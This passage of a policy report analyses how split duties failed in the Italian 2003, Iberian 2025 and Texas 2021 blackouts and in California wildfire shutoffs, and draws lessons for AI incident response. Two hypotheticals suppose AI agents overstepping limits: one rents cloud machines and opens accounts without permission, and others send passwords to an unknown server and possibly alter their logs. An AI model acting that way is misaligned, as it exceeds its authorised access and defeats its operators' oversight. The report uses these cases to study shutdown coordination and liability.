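| 03:25 | 24 | Sils–Soazza short-circuits against a tree and trips; Italy separates from the European grid 12 seconds later |
| 03:28 | 26 | The Italian grid collapses |

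Italy was importing about a quarter of its electricity that night. It was using 3,500 megawatts, about half as much as it was importing, to pump water uphill into reservoirs so that the water could generate electricity later.

After the first failure, the Sils–Soazza line carried around 110% of its normal limit. UCTE's investigators calculated that it could carry this load for about 15 minutes before it sagged too far, and found that the operators did not know this. The operators spent the first minutes trying to reconnect the failed line, but an automatic device prevented it. The alternating voltages on the two sides of the gap were 42 degrees out of step, and the device allowed no more than 30. AEEG and CRE argue that the Swiss companies could have predicted this with a simple calculation the day before.

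ETRANS then made its only call to Rome. Italy was importing up to 300 megawatts more than the agreed schedule, and ETRANS asked GRTN to remove that excess. The cut took effect after 19 minutes. According to UCTE, a cut of this size might just have kept the line within its limits if it had taken effect within 15 minutes, the weather had been favourable and the trees had been far enough away.

It also had little effect on the line in question. AEEG and CRE found that GRTN actually reduced imports by 425 megawatts, 270 by raising generation in central and southern Italy and 155 by slowing pumps in the north-west. But the reduction was spread across all of Italy's northern borders, and the flow from Switzerland hardly changed.

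ETRANS had a better plan in its written checklist. If the Mettlen–Lavorgo line was lost, the operator was to phone GRTN and say, in Italian, "Fermare pompe, aumentare produzione!" (stop pumps, increase production). Many of the pumps were near the Swiss border, where stopping them would have relieved the line most, and no household would have lost power. GRTN could have stopped them in about five minutes. If ETRANS had asked at 03:11, the pumps would have stopped at about 03:16, barely inside the limit. If it had asked as soon as the first line failed, they would have stopped with ten minutes to spare.

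Once Italy was on its own, relays shed 10,900 megawatts of pumps and customers, far more than the lost imports. That would probably have been enough if Italy's power stations had kept running, but the voltage in northern Italy had collapsed during the separation, and generators supplying about 7,500 megawatts tripped. In a similar separation in 1993, the voltage held and load shedding saved most of the Italian grid.

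### Two accounts of one phone call

ETRANS said its operator told GRTN about the failed line and the overload on Sils–Soazza, and asked for 300 megawatts. GRTN said he mentioned neither line and only asked for the 300 megawatts. Neither side gave the investigators a recording.

GRTN received live readings from the main Swiss lines but waited for a call. UCTE's experts concluded that having the data did not make GRTN responsible for acting on it, because the lines were outside its area.

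ETRANS should also have sent GRTN a fax. In September 2000 the same two Swiss lines had failed 25 minutes apart, and Italy had prevented a collapse by raising its generation by 1,800 megawatts. Switzerland, Italy and France then agreed to fax one another whenever a critical line was in trouble. On the night of the blackout, ETRANS logged its first fax to GRTN at 04:34, more than an hour after Italy had lost power. GRTN said it received the first one at 09:41.

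Each country's authorities blamed the other. The Swiss Federal Office of Energy stated in *SFOE report underscores need for binding electricity trading regulations throughout Europe* (2003) that ETRANS asked for the reduction "immediately" and that the Italian operator reacted too slowly. The chairman of ETRANS told reporters, "we acted correctly and quickly enough." AEEG and CRE blamed the Swiss companies for almost everything. Both accounts came from interested parties. The Swiss companies refused to give AEEG and CRE any data, and both ETRANS and GRTN had representatives on UCTE's committee.

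A nine-minute delay does not seem immediate. If ETRANS's version of the call is true, GRTN knew that a line was overloaded, which makes the Swiss complaint about GRTN's ten minutes stronger. But both sides agree on the figure of 300 megawatts, which was too little regardless of what else the two operators told each other.

They also disagreed about whether the grid had been safe beforehand. UCTE concluded that Switzerland was complying with the N-1 rule, because Italy's pumps were available as a remedy. AEEG and CRE replied that the rule allowed a country to count on a neighbour's help only by prior agreement. ETRANS was relying on pumps that it did not control. It had no formal agreement with GRTN about them, though the two were in the habit of helping when asked.

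In December 2003 the two organisations agreed that each would secure its own grid with its own remedies, and that they would settle any shared remedies in advance. They installed direct phone lines and voice recorders, and began holding a week of joint training each year, which included standard phrases for emergencies. ETRANS also proposed a button that would set off an alarm in the other control room.

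### Too much voltage in Spain

By 2025, European grid operators were working under binding EU regulations. At 12:33 on April 28, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association that succeeded UCTE, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years. ENTSO-E's expert panel published its final report in March 2026 and concluded that the voltage had risen too high. There was no shortage of electricity when the trouble began.

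Voltage is comparable to the pressure in a water pipe. Operators control it with reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. High-voltage lines supply reactive power when they carry little current, so voltage tends to be high at those times, for example on a mild, sunny day when solar panels meet much of the local demand.

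The large rotating generators in gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants can adjust how much reactive power they absorb as the voltage changes. Most Spanish wind and solar plants at the time absorbed it in a fixed ratio to their output, so when a plant reduced its output, it also absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose.

In the half hour before the blackout, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed the swings by connecting more lines and reducing exports to France, both of which tend to raise the voltage. Then generators began to trip. When a generator trips because the voltage is too high, it also stops absorbing reactive power, which raises the voltage for those still connected. Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in most of continental Europe, which left a smaller margin before relays act.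 The cascade lasted about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation.

Load shedding could not save the grid. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines and tends to raise the voltage, which would have helped in Ohio in 2003 but tended to make matters worse in Spain. The relays shed load anyway because they measured frequency, which had fallen after so many generators were lost.

### Too few plants, or plants that did too little

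Red Eléctrica, the Spanish transmission operator, decides each day which conventional plants must run to control the voltage. Those plants must then absorb reactive power as the rules require. The dispute is about whether the operator or the plants failed.

The Spanish government's inquiry, which reported in June 2025, blamed both. Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten such plants for April 28. When one became unavailable the evening before, Red Eléctrica did not schedule a replacement, and the number running was the lowest so far that year. The inquiry also found that several of the plants were paid to control voltage but did not respond properly to the operator's settings, and that some supplied reactive power when they should have been absorbing it. Some generators also disconnected when they should not have.

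Red Eléctrica answered that its planning had been correct and that the blackout would not have happened if the conventional plants had followed the rules. Aelec, an association whose members include Iberdrola and Endesa, said that the plants had complied and that Red Eléctrica had not scheduled enough of them. Associations of wind and solar plant owners pointed out, in a statement carried by Strategic Energy, that the law did not yet allow renewable plants to take part in voltage control. Spain changed that rule in June 2025.

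ENTSO-E's panel did not choose between them. It listed causes including gaps in voltage control, differences in how operators and plants regulated voltage, and the generator disconnections. It described a "perfect storm of multiple factors" (quoted in Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). Red Eléctrica, which had an expert on the panel, still denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

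Both complaints may be true. Suppose that holding the voltage down takes 1,000 units of absorption, and the operator schedules ten plants, expecting 100 units from each. They deliver only 70 each, which leaves the grid 300 short. The blackout would not have happened if each plant had delivered 100 units, or if the operator had scheduled fifteen plants that delivered 70 each.

What would have prevented the blackout therefore does not settle who was responsible for it. The plants' performance on earlier days would be more useful evidence. If they had regularly absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, Red Eléctrica should arguably have noticed and scheduled more plants. If the shortfall was new, the plants would seem to bear more of the responsibility.

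### Fines and lawsuits as of December 2026

Spain's markets and competition regulator, the CNMC, has opened more than 100 case files. Three allege "very serious" infringements, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). When the CNMC president's term ended in June 2026, possible fines of 558 million euros still awaited a decision, according to Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026).

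The first fines will be much smaller. By December 3 the CNMC had proposed amounts for the first of them, which are for minor infringements and capped at 600,000 euros, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last.

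The CNMC has also criticised how Red Eléctrica coordinated the recovery, which took 16 hours in Spain. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the CNMC wants the operator to have more control over the plants that restart the grid, and that nobody had ever fully tested the restart procedure.

In October 2026 the oil company Repsol sued Iberdrola, Endesa and Naturgy for 120 million euros because the blackout had damaged equipment and forced its refineries into emergency operation. The three companies had contracts to supply the refineries (Irigoyen, 2026, *Spanish energy company Repsol sues Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for 120 million*). Repsol also named Red Eléctrica as jointly liable. Many insurers had already taken legal action before the blackout's first anniversary to keep their claims from lapsing, and some are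 pursuing Red Eléctrica. People in the industry expect the litigation to last more than two years. Such claims can succeed, since an earlier suit by Repsol's subsidiary Petronor ended with a ruling that Iberdrola must pay nearly 18 million euros.

### Would a command have saved Italy?

GRTN could have refused the request but didn't, so an order for the same 300 megawatts would have failed in the same way.

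The lack of authority may have mattered earlier, by limiting what ETRANS asked for. ETRANS had no right to use Italy's pumps, but it could fairly expect Italy to keep to the agreed schedule, and it requested only that. This is a guess about one operator's thinking, and he may simply not have looked at the checklist that night. Italy had given far more help in 2000, even though no one could order it to.

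Some evidence suggests that requests fail when they are burdensome to grant. While GRTN was restoring the grid, it asked distribution companies in the north to cut power to industrial customers and begin rotating blackouts, because the reservoirs were running low. UCTE records that the response "was not effective".

The Spanish blackout shows that binding duties can also fail. The conventional plants had obligations and were paid to meet them, but according to the government, several did not respond properly. The North American rule requires a recipient to report when it cannot carry out an instruction, which would have helped only if the plants knew they were falling short. An operator also has to measure each plant's response itself, while there is still time to call on others.

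The same mistakes could occur with an AI agent. Suppose a retailer, the deployer, uses an agent to manage its orders. The developer runs the model, and a cloud provider rents the retailer the machines that run the rest of the program. One night the agent starts renting extra machines and opening accounts on them. The cloud provider sees that the retailer has exceeded its quota and asks it to come back within the limit. The retailer's night staff switch off unrelated test machines, usage falls to the limit, and the agent carries on. The request failed because the provider, like ETRANS, specified a total when the danger came from one particular place.

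A better message would identify the account and say what it is doing, what has to stop, and by when. The cloud provider would then check for itself that the activity had stopped. It has one advantage over ETRANS, because its terms of service usually let it suspend an account without the customer's consent. The developer can generally cut off the retailer's access to the model in the same way. But the cloud provider and the developer may have no contract with each other, so if the cloud provider phones the developer first, it can only ask the developer to act. Hugging Face was in an even weaker position in July 2026, since it did not know whose agents were attacking it and had nobody to phone.

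### A duty split three ways

After both European blackouts, each party could point to something another had failed to do. That does not prove that sharing the duty caused the failures, because people look for someone else to blame after most accidents, and an organisation with sole responsibility can also fail, as FirstEnergy did in the hours when only its own operators could have cut demand.

The evidence that the split itself did harm is fairly good in Italy. ETRANS relied on pumps that GRTN had not promised, and GRTN watched readings from lines that it had no duty to protect. The evidence is weaker in Spain, at least until the CNMC decides its cases. Spain also could not have given the whole duty to one party, because many plants have to control voltage locally and somebody with a wider view has to decide which of them should run.

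Responsibility for the retailer's agent would be just as easy to dispute, because the retailer, the developer and the cloud provider could each have a valid point. The retailer could argue that the developer should have trained the model not to rent machines without permission. The developer could reply that the retailer gave the agent an account that allowed it to rent them. The cloud provider could say that it only supplied the computers.

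Giving each company separate, measurable duties would leave less to argue about. The developer might have to cut off a customer's access to the model within five minutes of a confirmed call. The deployer might have to revoke every credential it had given the agent, and the cloud provider might have to freeze the machines without deleting them, to preserve the evidence. The companies could rehearse these steps and record how long each one took. They would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a confirmed call, or they would spend the first ten minutes deciding.

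Joint liability of the kind Repsol is seeking would let an injured customer sue without first working out which company was at fault. It would be less useful to the night staff, who need to know which company should act first. If whichever company notices the danger immediately shuts down its own part, it could make things worse for the others. The Spanish generators did roughly that, and each one that disconnected to protect itself made the voltage worse for the rest. If the developer cuts off the model while the agent is moving order records between two databases, some of the retailer's orders may end up in neither. The three companies would need to work out in advance which parts can safely stop on their own and in what order the others should follow.

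## The blackouts ordered in Texas in February 2021 and the lawsuits that followed

In February 2021, the Texas grid operator faced few of the problems that had defeated operators in Ohio and Italy. It had clear authority, recognised the danger in time and ordered a large enough cut in demand. The utilities obeyed, and the grid did not collapse. But millions of people lost power in freezing weather, some for days, and the courts have since dismissed most of the claims that they and their families brought.

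### The night of February 15

The operator was the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), a nonprofit corporation overseen by the state's Public Utility Commission. ERCOT is the reliability coordinator for most of Texas, and its grid carries about 90% of the state's electricity. The Texas Supreme Court describes the grid as the only one on the US mainland that lies within a single state. Its links to neighbouring grids are small, so Texas could import little power.

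On February 8 ERCOT told companies in its area to prepare for the cold, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021). A week later, the cold had raised demand for heating while causing some power plants to shut down, others to run below capacity, and others to fail to start. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) puts the lost generation at an average of 34,000 megawatts for more than two days, nearly half of Texas's record winter demand.

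In the early hours of February 15, the grid's frequency fell below 59.4 hertz and stayed there for more than four minutes. After nine minutes at that level, relays would have begun disconnecting power plants to protect their turbines, and losing those plants would probably have brought down the whole grid. ERCOT declared a level 3 emergency, the highest, and ordered utilities to shed load. It increased the cuts until they reached about 20,000 megawatts, thirteen times what might have saved Cleveland in 2003. The federal report, quoted in American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*, calls this the largest manually controlled load shedding in US history. The cuts left over 4.5 million Texans without electricity, some for four days.

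Frequency was a good trigger in Texas, as it had not been in Ohio. The whole grid was short of generation, so frequency measured the danger directly and operators had little to argue about. The order itself is hard to fault, because if the grid had collapsed, Texas would have had to restart it mostly on its own, with many of its power plants already frozen.

### ERCOT set the amount and the utilities chose the customers

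ERCOT decided how many megawatts to cut, and the transmission and distribution utilities, which own the wires to people's homes, decided whom to disconnect. This division is sensible because ERCOT can see whether the grid is in balance, while a local utility is more likely to know which line feeds a nursing home.

The utilities had no say in the total amount of load to shed. In June 2025, the Texas Supreme Court ruled on the lawsuits against them in *In re Oncor Electric Delivery Co. LLC*, where Justice Debra Lehrmann noted that utilities must carry out load shedding orders "without delay" in a level 3 emergency. A utility that breaks ERCOT's rules can be fined or lose its certificate to operate.

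Utilities usually try to rotate such outages, so that one neighbourhood gets its power back when the next loses it. Suppose a utility has 100 local lines that carry equal loads. It keeps 25 on because they serve hospitals and other critical customers, and another 25 because they belong to the automatic load shedding scheme. Cutting those by hand would leave less for the relays to cut if the frequency fell further. If ERCOT orders the utility to cut 25 lines' worth of demand, the remaining 50 lines can take turns. If ERCOT orders 50, all of those lines lose power and stay off until ERCOT reduces the order, while homes on the exempt lines keep their heating.

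Something like this seems to have happened in 2021. Oncor, one of the largest utilities, argued that ERCOT's orders made rotating the outages impossible, according to WBAP's *Texas Supreme Court Weighs Liability of Power Providers*. The people suing the utilities reply that the companies had put too many lines in the automatic scheme. In the example, moving ten lines out of that scheme would have left 60 lines to share 50 outages, so each could have had power for four hours a day. Future cuts may be spread a little more widely, because a 2025 Texas law will let ERCOT direct some large new users with backup generators to run them or reduce their demand (ERCOT, 2026).

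*Texas Courts Cold as Ice to Winter Storm Uri Victims* (Curriden, 2026) describes one of the deaths. Lauralene Butler Jackson, 84, was alone in her Arlington home when the electricity went off for days. She died on February 16. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that more than 240 people died during the freeze and that some estimates of the damage exceed $300 billion. Some of those deaths and some of that damage would probably have happened even with the power on, so neither figure measures the effect of ERCOT's order alone.

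Some of the cuts may also have deepened the shortage. Many power plants burn natural gas, and the equipment that produces and moves the gas often runs on electricity. *How Texas' power grid failed in 2021* (Cai, Douglas and Ferman, 2022) calls the two systems "co-dependent". If a utility cuts a 5-megawatt line that supplies gas compressors, and a 300-megawatt power plant then runs out of fuel, the grid is 295 megawatts worse off and ERCOT has to order further cuts.

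The plaintiffs allege that this happened on a large scale. According to their filings, power losses knocked out more than half of the state's gas supply and caused as much as a fifth of the outages. They say the utilities had been warned about the danger a decade earlier, and that at least one utility's list of critical facilities grew almost fivefold within days of the storm's arrival. No court has tested these claims, but if the list did grow that much, it must have been badly incomplete when the utility first needed it.

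### Who could be sued

By Curriden's count, about 31,600 people and businesses sued more than 220 energy companies, and 246 of the cases concern deaths. The Texas Supreme Court assigned all the lawsuits to one judge, Sylvia Matthews. *Winter Storm Uri Litigation Timeline* (Curriden, 2025) lists the main rulings, which differ by type of defendant.

| Defendant | Part in the blackouts | Result |
|---|---|---|
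| ERCOT | Ordered the cuts | Immune, under a Texas Supreme Court ruling of June 2023 |
| Transmission and distribution utilities | Chose which customers to disconnect | Only claims of gross negligence remain |
| Power generators | Owned the plants that failed | All claims over deaths, injuries and damage ended in March 2026 |
| Gas companies | Supplied fuel to many of those plants | Judge Matthews dismissed the claims in January 2023 because the companies' conduct was too remote from the harm |

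The generators' win is perhaps the most surprising result, since the blackouts began with their plants. A Houston appeals court ruled in December 2023 that the claims against them had no basis in law or fact. According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the law firm that represented more than 40 of the generators, the ruling means that they owed no common-law duty to supply electricity directly to homes or businesses. In the Texas market, generators sell their power to other companies, which sell it to the public. The Texas Supreme Court let the ruling stand in March 2026 without giving reasons, and four of its nine justices took no part.

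In separate litigation, an investment firm that had acquired claims from thousands of customers accused gas companies and others of withholding gas to raise its price. Davidson (2026) reports in *Court tosses investment firm's Winter Storm Uri claims* that an appeals court dismissed that litigation too.

### Why ERCOT is immune

Sovereign immunity protects a state from lawsuits to which it has not consented. The Texas Supreme Court had never decided whether ERCOT, a private corporation, had this immunity. The question came before the court in *CPS Energy v. ERCOT*. CPS, San Antonio's city-owned electricity utility, alleged that ERCOT had unlawfully underpaid it to cover losses from other companies' unpaid bills after the storm, according to a summary by the Texas Supreme Court (2023). The court decided the case together with an older one, in which the power plant investor Panda accused ERCOT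 of issuing misleading forecasts.

The court ruled for ERCOT five to four. The majority reasoned that ERCOT "provides an essential governmental service", as The Texas Tribune's *ERCOT can't be sued over power grid failures during 2021 winter storm* (2023) reports. Courthouse News quotes Chief Justice Nathan Hecht as writing that ERCOT would have to raise its fee to cover a judgment, so consumers would pay more for electricity. The court also held that the Public Utility Commission had exclusive jurisdiction over the companies' claims.

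Justices Jeff Boyd and John Devine, joined by two colleagues, dissented. They agreed that ERCOT was a "governmental unit", but argued that Texas law had not made this private corporation an arm of the state, so courts should be able to hear claims against it. Their concern seems reasonable. Lawmakers who give a public task to a private body can also decide whether people may sue it, and if they have said nothing, a court that grants immunity makes that choice for them.

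A federal appeals court took a different view of ERCOT's status in 2024, holding in a dispute with the bankrupt electricity retailer Entrust that ERCOT was not an arm of Texas and had no immunity in federal court. The six factors the court considered were evenly split, and it gave most weight to the source of ERCOT's funding, according to 600 Camp's *ERCOT Abstention* (2024). The ruling did not help Entrust's creditors in the end. The Texas Lawbook reports that in March 2026 a bankruptcy judge found ERCOT immune from liability under Texas law, even for gross negligence.

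ERCOT's immunity is therefore much broader than the protection for approved load shedding that the U.S.-Canada task force recommended in 2004. It depends on what kind of organisation ERCOT is, so it also covers disputes about bills and forecasts, which do not need to be settled urgently.

### The $9,000 price

Disconnecting customers reduces measured demand, which can lower the price of electricity during a shortage. In response, the Public Utility Commission issued two emergency orders of its own to ERCOT during the storm, raising the price to the legal maximum of $9,000 per megawatt-hour. The Texas Supreme Court explained in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* that the aim was to attract any generation that could still run and to persuade large industrial users to use less.

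High prices could not thaw frozen power plants, and some companies that had to buy electricity went bankrupt. Luminant, a generating company, said it lost $2.9 billion because of the orders. An appeals court ruled in March 2023 that the commission had exceeded its powers by setting a price. The Texas Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024, more than three years after the storm.

For fifteen months in between, the companies had a judgment that the price they had paid or received was unlawful. The electricity had already been used, so a court could only have redistributed the money. Reviewing an emergency order in court afterwards is of limited use to those who had to obey it unless they know in advance who will bear the cost if the order turns out to be invalid.

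### The utilities that carried out the order

The utilities do not share ERCOT's immunity. In April 2024 another Houston appeals court dismissed the ordinary negligence claims against them, because Texas common law imposes no duty of ordinary care over emergency power interruptions. It let the claims of gross negligence and intentional nuisance go ahead. The utilities' appeal led to *In re Oncor*.

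In law, a nuisance is a condition that substantially interferes with people's use and enjoyment of their land. The Texas Supreme Court identified the alleged nuisance as the prolonged freezing temperatures, noted that the utilities had not created or prolonged them, and permanently dismissed the nuisance claims. The plaintiffs might fairly reply that the cold entered their homes only when the heating went off, but the court treated that as a failure to protect people from a nuisance, which is not enough to support a nuisance claim.

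Gross negligence requires that a defendant know of an extreme risk and go ahead without caring what happens to others. The court looked separately at three periods: the utilities' preparations, their first response to ERCOT's orders, and the days that followed. It gave the utilities strong protection for the first response, when they had to disconnect a great many customers quickly. The plaintiffs had alleged nothing to suggest that the utilities were doing less than their best.

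The court was more open to claims about the preparations and the later days. A court will presume that a utility was not consciously indifferent if ERCOT's guidelines plausibly required it to act as it did. To overcome that presumption, the plaintiffs must allege that the utility could have reduced the deaths and injuries without breaking the rules but chose not to. An incomplete list of gas facilities might support such a claim, since ERCOT's order to cut a certain number of megawatts did not require a utility to cut power to the compressors. The court found the existing complaints insufficient but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them.

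The court did not decide whether the utilities owed their customers a common-law duty in these circumstances, or whether their standard terms of service excused them because of the storm. A ruling for the utilities on either question could still end the litigation.

*Commitments and Contingencies*, an account of the lawsuits by CenterPoint Energy, one of the utilities, reports that about 220 lawsuits were pending at the end of 2025 and that most plaintiffs had filed new complaints by early 2026. It also reports that Judge Matthews had dismissed one test case because the plaintiffs had not included a sufficient statement from a qualified engineer, and that they had appealed. Curriden reported in February 2026 that no witness had given a deposition and no case had a trial date. The companies' lawyers were planning another appeal, which could add two years.

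### Speed, preparation and who pays

The events of 2021 give only modest support to the usual argument for immunity, which is that it helps operators act in time, since someone with less than five minutes to save a grid should not spend any of that time thinking about a lawsuit. ERCOT ordered the blackouts more than two years before the state's highest court declared it immune. The utilities had no such immunity, and they disconnected customers anyway. They had a legal duty to obey and could have been penalized for refusing.

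Immunity probably matters more to people who have a choice. A utility that obeys ERCOT can point to the order, but ERCOT's operator had to decide when to give it and how much power to cut. Utilities that cut power on their own judgment, to keep their lines from starting wildfires, also have no order to point to.

Chief Justice Hecht's point about who pays is stronger. ERCOT gets its money from a fee that electricity consumers ultimately pay, so a judgment against it would take money from some Texans and give it to others. Curriden reports that the Texas Civil Justice League, a business group, made a similar argument about private companies. It warned that a $10 billion verdict would move wealth from 23 million Texans to the plaintiffs and their lawyers.

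But some transfer of that kind might be fair, because the people who lost their heating did so to keep the grid running for everyone else. Maritime law has an old rule for such cases, called general average. When a captain throws some of the cargo overboard to save the ship, the owners of the ship and the remaining cargo share the loss, even though the captain did nothing wrong. A fund paid for through electricity bills could work the same way, letting a state protect its operators without leaving the people they disconnected to bear the whole loss.

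Insurance already spreads part of the loss. Policyholders made more than 500,000 claims after the storm, and insured losses came to about $10.3 billion. But insurance is better at paying for burst pipes than for deaths, and it does not cover people who had no policy. More than 1,300 insurers have also sued to recover what they paid.

Immunity could do the most harm by discouraging companies from preparing for future storms. Mikal Watts, who represents 6,000 of the plaintiffs, told Curriden that the court's grant of immunity to the energy companies was "almost guaranteeing that this will happen again and again." Watts has an interest in the case, but the companies had warnings. FERC counts the storm as the fourth episode of extreme cold in ten years to endanger the US grid. The record for winter demand in Texas was 65,915 megawatts, set in January 2018, and ERCOT expected peak winter demand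 to grow by 1,000 to 3,000 megawatts a year, which gives 68,915 to 74,915 by 2021. Demand during the storm peaked at 69,692. The companies' lead lawyer calls the storm unprecedented, which may be true of the weather, but demand was near the bottom of the forecast range.

It is less clear that lawsuits would have led to better preparation. Generators and utilities had no court-declared immunity in the years before the storm, and many were still unprepared. The Texas legislature later passed measures to prepare power companies for extreme weather, and direct requirements may well do more than the remote possibility of a verdict. But companies may have ignored that possibility because they expected to win, so their behavior before 2021 is weak evidence of how they would act if courts regularly held them liable.

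The court's approach to the utilities seems better than ERCOT's blanket immunity, because it protects a hurried response but still allows questions about careless planning. So far, though, it has helped neither side much. Legal industry analysts working with The Texas Lawbook estimate that the companies involved in the storm litigation spent $400 million to $480 million on outside lawyers over five years. No jury heard any of the victims' cases in that time.

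### Halting an agent that others depend on

Suppose a developer runs the model behind agents that order medicines for several hundred pharmacies. At two in the morning, an engineer sees some of the agents sending passwords to an unknown server. She cannot tell which agents are affected, so she halts them all. An investigation later confirms that she was right. But the halt stops the overnight orders, a pharmacy runs short of insulin, and one of its patients is hospitalized.

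Immunity might not have made the engineer act faster. The developer's contracts can limit what the pharmacies may claim from it, and an employee rarely pays damages herself. She is more likely to hesitate because a halt could lose the company customers, and immunity would not prevent that. Immunity would probably make more difference to a cloud provider. A provider that suspends a customer's account on incomplete evidence risks being sued by that customer, and it has less to gain from stopping an agent it did not build.

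Immunity would affect the patient more directly than it affected people harmed by the Texas blackouts. ERCOT did not own the power plants that froze, so its immunity did not in itself protect the companies whose plants failed. In the pharmacy case, the developer both built the faulty agents and halted them. If it were immune because of the kind of organisation it is, as ERCOT is, the patient could not sue over the halt or over the defect that made it necessary. Immunity would do less damage if it covered only the decision to halt, because the patient could still sue over how the developer built and tested the agents, or over the pharmacy's failure to keep another way of ordering insulin.

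The effect on preparation is also a serious concern, because a safe halt depends on work done long beforehand. The developer would need to know which customers cannot safely lose their agents overnight, much as a Texas utility needed a complete list of gas facilities. It would also need to look for circular dependencies. If the agents that check the company's backups or watch for intruders run on the same model, halting everything could disable the tools needed to find out what went wrong.

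A court could apply the presumption from *In re Oncor* and protect an engineer who followed approved guidelines when halting AI agents. ERCOT's guidelines existed before the storm and had the force of law. Few AI companies have comparable guidelines, so a judge would have little to measure the engineer's decision against. If the agents had altered their logs, the judge could also have trouble telling a justified halt from a false alarm. A developer might also cut off a customer over an unpaid bill and claim that it was responding to an emergency.

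Protection could therefore come with conditions. A developer might have to preserve the logs, report its reasons within a few days, and show that it had kept an up-to-date list of customers who needed warning or a slower shutdown. A developer that had never asked the pharmacies what would happen if their agents stopped could still halt them, but it would have to pay for the harm that asking could have prevented.

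## Wildfire power shutoffs and liability for acting or not acting

On a dry, windy day, a branch that hits a power line can throw sparks into the grass and start a wildfire. The utility that owns the line can prevent this by switching it off before the wind arrives. But everyone the line serves then loses power, sometimes for days, even though there might never have been a fire.

In 2021 ERCOT could see the frequency falling, and the Texas utilities had to obey its orders. A utility deciding whether to cut power before a windstorm has more time, but it has only a forecast, and usually nobody orders it to act. It can also be sued for either choice. Customers in California sued a utility for cutting their power, and residents of Oregon sued another for leaving the power on.

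### California's rules for switching off

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) was slow to accept preventive shutoffs. Justice Liu (2023), in *Gantner v. PG&E Corp*, recounts that the CPUC refused San Diego Gas & Electric's request for a shutoff programme in 2009 and told the company to weigh the lower risk of fire against the burden on customers. The CPUC issued guidelines for that company in 2012 and extended them to all investor-owned utilities in 2018, after what was then the most destructive wildfire season on record. It issued fuller guidelines in 2019.

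The utility decides whether to cut the power, because the CPUC reasons that only the utility knows its equipment well enough to choose the moment. The CPUC allows a shutoff only as a last resort. The utility must reasonably believe that there is an "imminent and significant" risk, such as strong winds toppling its lines onto dry vegetation. It must also identify the dangers of cutting the power and conclude that the benefits outweigh them.

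Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), one of California's largest utilities, considers several conditions rather than a single wind speed when deciding whether to shut off power. Its *Public Safety Power Shutoff Tips to Help You and Your Family Prepare* (2021) lists conditions including humidity of about 30% or less, forecast winds above 20 miles an hour with gusts above 30 to 40, dry vegetation, and an official fire-weather warning. According to CBS News, the company's meteorologists also use their own index of fire potential and a model of the power failures that wind is likely to cause.

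Utilities must notify affected customers as soon as practicable and plan how to reduce the harm to them. PG&E tries to reach local governments and first responders before it contacts customers. After each shutoff, the utility must promptly report to the CPUC, which can review whether the decision was reasonable.

Before restoring power, the utility waits for the weather to pass. Crews then inspect the lines, because a line with a branch lying across it could start a fire as soon as the current returns. PG&E began switching off lines in one area at 22:45 on January 12, 2025, and gave the last "all-clear" at 15:20 on January 15, almost 65 hours later (PG&E, 2025). In its notices to customers, PG&E gives the restoration time as 24 hours after the severe weather.

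The inspection also gives some evidence of whether the shutoff was worthwhile. After a shutoff in August 2021, PG&E sent out more than 1,300 ground patrols and 33 helicopters. They found at least ten cases of damage or hazards, at least four of which could have started a fire had the lines been live (PG&E, 2021). PG&E had an interest in finding such cases, and those that could have started a fire might not have. Still, operators who shed load usually have weaker evidence that the cut prevented something worse.

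### Why Gantner could not sue over the 2019 shutoffs

PG&E cut power repeatedly in the autumn of 2019, while it was in bankruptcy largely because of claims over earlier wildfires. Anthony Gantner filed a class action for $2.5 billion on behalf of residents and businesses that had lost power, citing spoiled food, dead phones, lack of running water and lost business. He argued that PG&E's decades of neglecting its grid had made the shutoffs necessary. He did not allege that they broke the CPUC's rules.

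One section of California's Public Utilities Code lets people sue a utility for unlawful conduct. Another, section 1759, bars lawsuits that would interfere with the CPUC's work. Courts apply section 1759 when the CPUC had authority to adopt a policy, the CPUC had used that authority, and the lawsuit would undermine the policy. Both sides accepted the first two points, so the case depended on the third.

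The California Supreme Court ruled unanimously for PG&E. Liu gave two main reasons. The CPUC wants utilities to weigh only public safety when deciding on a shutoff, and the prospect of paying billions in damages might influence them. A trial would also have a jury examine why the shutoffs happened and whether PG&E could have avoided them, alongside the CPUC's own review. The court had taken a similar approach to drinking water, letting people sue a water company whose water failed the state's standards but not one whose water met them.

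Gantner objected that utilities would "get a free pass for their own negligence." Liu replied that customers could complain to the CPUC, which can penalise a utility. But the CPUC cannot award damages, and Liu accepted that some customers might get no compensation, a problem he left to the legislature. Loretta Lynch, a former CPUC president, and two others (2022) had argued that a regulator should not be able to immunise a utility merely by authorising one step in the chain of events that harmed someone.

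Lynch's objection is strong, because we can infer little about PG&E's maintenance of its lines from the approval of a shutoff. But under Gantner's theory, a utility would have owed more for switching off its lines the worse it had maintained them, so the owner of the most dangerous lines would have had the strongest reason to leave them live. Ideally, a company sued over poor maintenance would pay for the neglect whether or not it later cut the power.

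The ruling is much narrower than ERCOT's immunity. It leaves open a lawsuit alleging that a utility negligently broke the CPUC's rules when it decided on a shutoff or carried one out. A more carefully framed claim about maintenance might also succeed. PG&E also argued that one of its own terms of service protected it whenever, in its "sole opinion", public safety required a power cut, but the court did not decide whether PG&E could rely on that term.

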